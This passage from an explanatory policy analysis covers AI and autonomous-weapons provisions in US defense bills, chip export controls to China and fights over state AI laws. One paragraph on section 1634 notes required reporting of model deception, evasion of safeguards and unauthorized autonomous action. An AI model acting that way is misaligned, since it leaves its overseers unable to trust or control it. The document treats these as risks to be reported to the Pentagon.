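Before soldiers receive the drone, a second review covers their training, the controls, the cybersecurity and an updated legal opinion. The approval lasts three years. If the company later sells a version that also targets radar trucks, the Army might treat it as a "substantially similar variant," which needs no new approval. The bill does not define that phrase, so a company could use one approval for versions that differ considerably, although the testing director could still order more tests.

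### How this differs from Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon already reviews autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, an internal policy that it last updated in January 2023. The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but has never clearly defined the phrase. The bill would write much of the directive into law, with some important changes:

| | Directive 3000.09 | Committee text |
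|---|---|---|
| Who can change it | The Pentagon | Congress |
| Who approves a weapon | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | One official or a designee, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs |
| Targeting software outside the weapon | Mostly not covered | Covered if it supports lethal targeting |
| Emergencies | The deputy defense secretary can waive the review | Nothing may prevent rapid deployment in a crisis, conflict or war |

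The bill covers more than the directive and would be more permanent, but its approval requirements are weaker. The directive requires three officials to agree, including the Pentagon's top policy official, while the bill would let a single research official, or a designee chosen by the defense secretary, approve the weapon. The bill's emergency clause is also looser, because it names no official who must approve an exception and does not require the Pentagon to tell Congress about one.

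Permanence became more important on June 5, 2026, when President Trump ordered a rewrite of Directive 3000.09, which a defense secretary can replace without asking Congress. Section 1647 would stay in force whatever the new directive contained, but section 1653 requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive," so parts of it could weaken if the rewrite weakened the directive. However, a clause in section 1647 describes the section as temporary, until the technology matures enough to need less oversight, though it sets no end date.

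### Too weak or too strict

Several Democrats wanted firmer limits. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced a bill that would also have banned AI from targeting nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association found the Senate committee's text less specific about domestic surveillance than rival Democratic proposals. Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross has urged governments to ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Senate committee's bill would allow such weapons after review.

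The bill gives the testing director a large new job, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut the director's office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association. With so few resources, the office could end up approving whatever test results a program sends it, or delaying everything.

The main argument that the rules are too strict is that testing would slow down updates. In Ukraine, drone makers change their software every few weeks as the enemy finds new ways to jam or deceive it. If each change required new tests, American drones would always be behind. This is a serious objection in peacetime, when the emergency clause would not help. Allowing similar variants to share an approval answers part of it. A better answer would be a fixed set of automated tests for routine updates, with full review only when a drone gains a new kind of target or loses a human control.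 The bill already calls for automated testing tools "whenever feasible."

### Rules for the companies that supply AI

Section 1634 covers AI suppliers with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either spent $1 billion on AI research over three years or use a model from a company that did. They would have to report both how they protect their models from theft and sabotage and worrying behavior by the models, including deception, evasion of safeguards and "unauthorized autonomous action." When a company learned of an acute national security risk, it would have 72 hours to notify the Pentagon, which would then have a week to notify the two Armed Services committees.

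Section 1651 would extend last year's restrictions on DeepSeek to Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and other Chinese developers, and to models derived from theirs. One entry reads "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax," which suggests hasty drafting. Section 1646 would put more companies' models on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its workforce. That would make it easier for the Pentagon to turn to other sources, as Wicker suggested in February, though there is no evidence that he proposed the section.

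### The proposed robotics command

The committee also wants a United States Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command. The command would prepare forces, run joint training, develop doctrine and make sure different services' systems work together. Other commands would use the systems in operations. Congress did something similar in the 1980s when it created Special Operations Command by law, because the services had neglected special operations forces.

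Accounts differ on whether section 917 would require the new command or only permit it. The Arms Control Association describes the section as a mandate. The section's title begins with "Establishment of," which is consistent with a mandate but does not prove there is one.

Section 921 is more modest, requiring the Air Force to plan for a single official to oversee its smaller drones and the Navy to study whether one office should control the budget for most of its uncrewed systems. Section 1653 requires the Joint Chiefs to write a doctrine for autonomous warfare that covers "fully autonomous units" as well as mixed units of people and machines.

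The Pentagon has its own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, so it may create one whatever Congress does. Establishing the command in law would make it harder for a later defense secretary to close, but would also set its structure before anyone knows how well it works.

### The House bill

The House passed its own bill, H.R. 8800. Field (2026) found in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that the House was generally friendlier to industry and the Senate "more rigid" at times, though that judgment covered innovation policy as a whole, not just AI. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House-passed bill with the text from Wicker's committee. The rules on autonomous weapons, the surveillance limit and the robotics command therefore remained proposals, which the two chambers' negotiators could rewrite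 or drop.

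## Chip exports to China and state AI laws in the defense bill

The negotiators who write the final NDAA also settle measures that neither armed services committee drafted. In 2025, members tried to add two such measures to Wicker's first NDAA as chair. One would have limited sales of advanced chips to China, and the other would have overridden state AI laws. In the Senate, the Banking Committee handles export controls, and the Commerce Committee, which Wicker used to chair, handles most rules for AI companies. By custom, an outside measure gets into the NDAA only if the chair and senior minority member of the responsible committee in each chamber, known as the "four corners," all agree.

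### The GAIN AI Act

Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence (GAIN AI) Act in August 2025. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, became its other leading supporter. Export Compliance Daily's *Key Senator Eyes Adding Export Control, Sanctions Provisions to NDAA* quotes the bill's claims that demand for advanced AI chips "far exceeds the supply" and that American firms were waiting "many months, if not longer," while chipmakers sold to buyers in countries under US arms embargoes.

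The bill required makers of advanced AI chips to fill all outstanding American orders before selling to China and other "countries of concern," and barred them from offering foreign buyers a better price, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

Suppose a company can make 100,000 advanced chips in a quarter. American customers have ordered 120,000, and a Chinese firm wants 10,000 and will pay double. Under the rule, the company would have to turn the Chinese firm down. If production rose to 130,000, the company could fill every American order and sell the other 10,000 to China, as long as other export controls allowed it. The rule would therefore have worked as a ban only during a shortage. That makes sense as industrial policy, but it is a strange way to protect national security, because a chip is just as useful to the Chinese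 military when American buyers have plenty.

Supporters mostly made an economic case. According to MacKenzie's *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one that Americans could not use. This is true of the best chips when factories are running at full capacity. The argument is less convincing for weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20, which was designed for the Chinese market and which few American companies wanted. Even so, making weaker chips can take up capacity that could go to better ones.

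Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, opposed the bill, as did the Semiconductor Industry Association. Microsoft supported it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Bill prioritizing American customers for AI chips not expected to make it* (2025). Microsoft buys many chips and would have received them sooner under the bill, while Nvidia would have lost customers. Nvidia said the bill addressed a problem that did not exist, because it did not deprive Americans of chips to serve foreign buyers. The White House sided with Nvidia. Supporters of selling to China argued more broadly that American chipmakers would keep their global lead by supplying Chinese developers, who might otherwise help a Chinese competitor grow.

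### Wicker's amendment

On September 4, 2025, Wicker proposed an amendment to add the GAIN AI Act to the NDAA. The amendment also contained sanctions on Chinese entities that finance opioid trafficking, penalties for countries that wrongfully detain Americans, and the repeal of a sanctions law on Syria. The senior Democrat on the Foreign Relations Committee had proposed that repeal in June.

This looks much more like a chair collecting his colleagues' proposals than a senator making a case for chip controls. Wicker did the same throughout the debate. The Congressional Record (2025) for October 9 lists an amendment from "Wicker (for Ernst)," meaning he formally offered it for Joni Ernst of Iowa. The legislative tracker LegiPlex shows that he did this for three other Republicans on the same day. One of their amendments would have renewed the Second Chance Act, which helps people leaving prison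 and is unrelated to defense. The bill the Senate passed also contained legislation on housing, the Coast Guard and illegal seafood, according to LegiScan's *US SB2296*.

Still, Wicker could have left the chip measure out as chair, and he included it while the world's most valuable chipmaker was lobbying against it. He was at least comfortable with it passing the Senate. The measure was in the manager's package, a group of amendments that the bill's leaders expect to pass without opposition. The Senate approved the bill as a whole on October 9, so there was no separate vote on the chip rule to show where Wicker or other senators stood.

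The House had passed its own NDAA a month earlier, 231 to 196, without the GAIN AI Act, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that the final agreement also left the act out, probably because Nvidia and the White House fought it. Banks later said that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to stop it. The act's absence from the House bill does not explain the outcome, because the FIGHT China Act, which would limit American investment in Chinese technology, was also in the Senate bill but not the House bill, and investment limits still made it into the final agreement.

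Wicker was one of the four senior members who negotiated the final text. He does not seem to have complained in public about losing the chip rule, and there is no public sign that he fought for it in private.

### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, one day after the negotiators released their text, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, its second most powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China. The U.S. government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The Express Tribune's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) described the decision as apparently ending the argument over whether to sell such chips to China.

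Jack Reed, Wicker's Democratic counterpart on Armed Services, and seven other senators called Trump's decision on chip sales to China "a colossal economic and national security failure." In *Reed & Congressional Colleagues Warn Trump’s U-Turn on AI Chip Sales*, published by Reed's office, they noted that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had just named the lack of advanced American chips as its biggest obstacle. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, warned that China would use the chips for its military and for surveillance.

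Wicker does not appear to have commented publicly on the decision, which is a little surprising because he had called China by far the most serious threat to the country. But Trump had not yet signed the NDAA, and Wicker, as a committee chair, had good reason to avoid a quarrel with the president, so his silence is poor evidence of whether he supported the decision.

### The blocked bill and the 2026 export controls

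In July 2026, Democrats voted against starting debate on Wicker's next NDAA, which included the new rules on autonomous weapons. Starting debate on a contested bill takes 60 votes, more than Republicans had. Wicker blamed the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, in a July 15 statement, *Chairman Wicker Issues Statement on the NDAA* (Office of Senator Roger Wicker, 2026). He said Democrats objected to the war in Iran and to the balance between military and domestic spending. He answered that the Senate had already voted on Iran dozens of times and that the defense bill was the wrong place to settle the rest of the budget.

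Wicker also said the Senate was losing 86 more amendments that leaders had ready, half from each party, including provisions "to ensure America stays ahead of China on chips and artificial intelligence." This is the closest he has come to endorsing chip controls in his own words. But he did not name a bill or explain what the provisions would do, and his purpose was to show that Democrats were blocking their own proposals. In the same sentence, he praised packages on crime and State Department oversight.

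The export controls came back in the year-end negotiations. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported on December 4 that House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the final package:

- The AI Overwatch Act, led by Banks, would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
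- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad, so that officials could find out when someone diverts them.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips, including those of the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron.

The AI Overwatch Act fixes the main weakness of the GAIN AI Act. It restricts sales to China based on how powerful a chip is, so the ban would hold even if American companies had all the chips they wanted. It also covers remote access. Currently, a Chinese developer that cannot import Blackwell chips may be able to rent time on them at a data center in a country such as Malaysia and train the same model there.

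The ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older and which the government still allows into China case by case. For licenses on other advanced chips, the bill would give Congress 30 days to block a sale. That power could be hard to use, since Congress rarely acts that quickly. The ban would last 18 months, so if the bill became law in December 2026, it could expire in mid-2028, when Blackwell chips will have been on the market for about three and a half years. Congress may be content with that if the aim is to keep China a few years behind.

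The MATCH Act covers chipmaking equipment, because controls on finished chips do less good if China can buy the machines to make its own. The United States does not directly control equipment makers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, so the bill would give allied governments 150 days to align their export rules with American ones. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead. ASML has told investors to expect about 20 percent of this year's revenue to come from China, which gives the Dutch government a strong reason to object.

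Wicker's fellow Republican Todd Tiahrt, a former congressman from Kansas, wanted the export measures kept out of the bill. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), he argued that Congress could protect American technology without harming the chip industry. It is also reasonable to want a separate debate on export controls that have large effects on allied companies, but separate bills on this subject have had little chance of a floor vote.

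Tim Scott, the South Carolina Republican who chairs the Banking Committee, was the last holdout. On December 3 he signaled support for the measures for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, already backed all three. Scott signaled his support just before a hearing at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

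As of December 4, leaders expected to release the package within days, and Congress had not voted on it. The measures are in a stronger position than the GAIN AI Act was a year earlier because the responsible lawmakers have agreed to them. There is still no good evidence that Wicker was the one who pushed for them.

### The 2025 vote on state AI laws

The fight over state AI laws began with the 2025 budget bill. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the bill. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) says the moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft, Meta and other large technology companies. Two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, also supported it.

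Marsha Blackburn, who had cosponsored Wicker's 2021 privacy bill, negotiated a five-year version of the moratorium with Cruz. The text in the Congressional Record (2025) tied it to $500 million in new federal grants for broadband and AI infrastructure. A state that took any of this money could not have enforced laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI systems. This would clearly have covered a law requiring companies to audit their hiring software. The state could still have enforced general laws on fraud, child safety or the use of a person's voice, unless they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI.

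The penalty could have been much larger than the $500 million. Federal officials could have taken back "grant funds awarded" to a state that broke the condition, and the text did not clearly limit this to the new money. A state that accepted a small AI grant and then enforced its own AI law might have lost a far larger broadband grant.

The compromise collapsed within a day. Blackburn and Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Commerce, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. Blackburn told the Senate that Congress had shown it could not legislate on new technology. Her first example was online privacy, on which Wicker had tried and failed to legislate. She said states were the ones protecting children and performers.

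The Senate adopted the amendment 99 to 1 at around 4:30 a.m. on July 1, 2025, according to EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025). The roll call in the Congressional Record lists Wicker among the 99. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only no vote.

Wicker's yes vote shows that he was willing to let this moratorium go, but not that he opposed overriding state AI laws. Cruz, the moratorium's sponsor, also voted yes. He had just withdrawn the compromise and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, since many of his colleagues would rather not vote on the matter. Once Cruz had given up, a senator who liked the idea of a moratorium had nothing to gain by voting to keep it. Wicker had also helped write the defense part of the same bill and presumably wanted it to pass.

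### Preemption and the FY2026 defense bill

The White House and House Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 to ban state AI laws, this time through Wicker's NDAA. Trump publicly asked Congress to add the ban on November 18. Two days later, Wicker told reporters that he hadn't "been focusing on" the issue, according to Government Technology's *White House Continues Push for AI Regulations Ban*. This was an odd remark from the bill's Senate manager, since the ban was one of the most contested proposals for the bill. He may have wanted to stay out of the argument.

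Rogers, Wicker's House counterpart, was more direct. "I'm going to be opposed to that," he said in the Washington Examiner's *AI regulation ban eludes White House despite defense bill push*, because the top Republicans and Democrats on the responsible House and Senate committees had not agreed. Cantwell was one of those leaders, as she had been in 2022 when she refused to sign on to Wicker's privacy bill. Reed opposed the ban as a gift to large technology companies. Two Republicans on the armed services committees also had doubts. Rob Wittman in the House worried about removing state rules without a thoughtful framework to replace them, and Mike Rounds in the Senate wanted national policy to borrow from what states had learned.

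Trump argued that preemption was needed because companies could not get "50 Approvals every time they want to do something" and the delay would lose the country its lead over China. This overstates what the state laws required. California's new law told large AI developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, which is a burden but not an approval process. Conflicting standards are a better argument. As the laws stood in late 2025, Colorado judged discrimination by an AI system's effects, while Texas required proof of intent, so the same hiring software could be illegal in Colorado and legal in Texas. A company can usually handle this by following the stricter law, but then one state in effect sets policy for the rest. Opponents replied that Congress was offering no rules in exchange, which would leave people exposed to scams, deepfakes and biased decisions until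 it acted. Some of them would accept preemption on better terms. A policy expert named Null at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told StateScoop that preemption might have had a role alongside a good federal standard. That seems the strongest position, since it answers the complaint about conflicting laws without leaving AI unregulated.

StateScoop's *State AI law moratorium omitted from 2026 defense bill* (2025) reported that the final NDAA text contained no preemption of state AI laws. The next morning, the same day he approved the H200 sales, Trump promised an executive order on the issue, and he signed one that week. A president cannot cancel state laws by order, so the administration had to rely on lawsuits and on threats to withhold federal money.

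In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a House draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years. Unlike the 2025 moratorium, the draft included federal rules, such as requiring the largest developers to publish how they deal with catastrophic risks. One safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found that, by mid-September, no AI bill had enough support to advance. House Speaker Mike Johnson thought AI companies could regulate themselves, while Cantwell still opposed letting a weak federal standard override state laws.

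Wicker appears to have made no public statement in 2026 on preemption or a general federal AI law. He has not said whether he wants the same exchange for AI as in his privacy bills.
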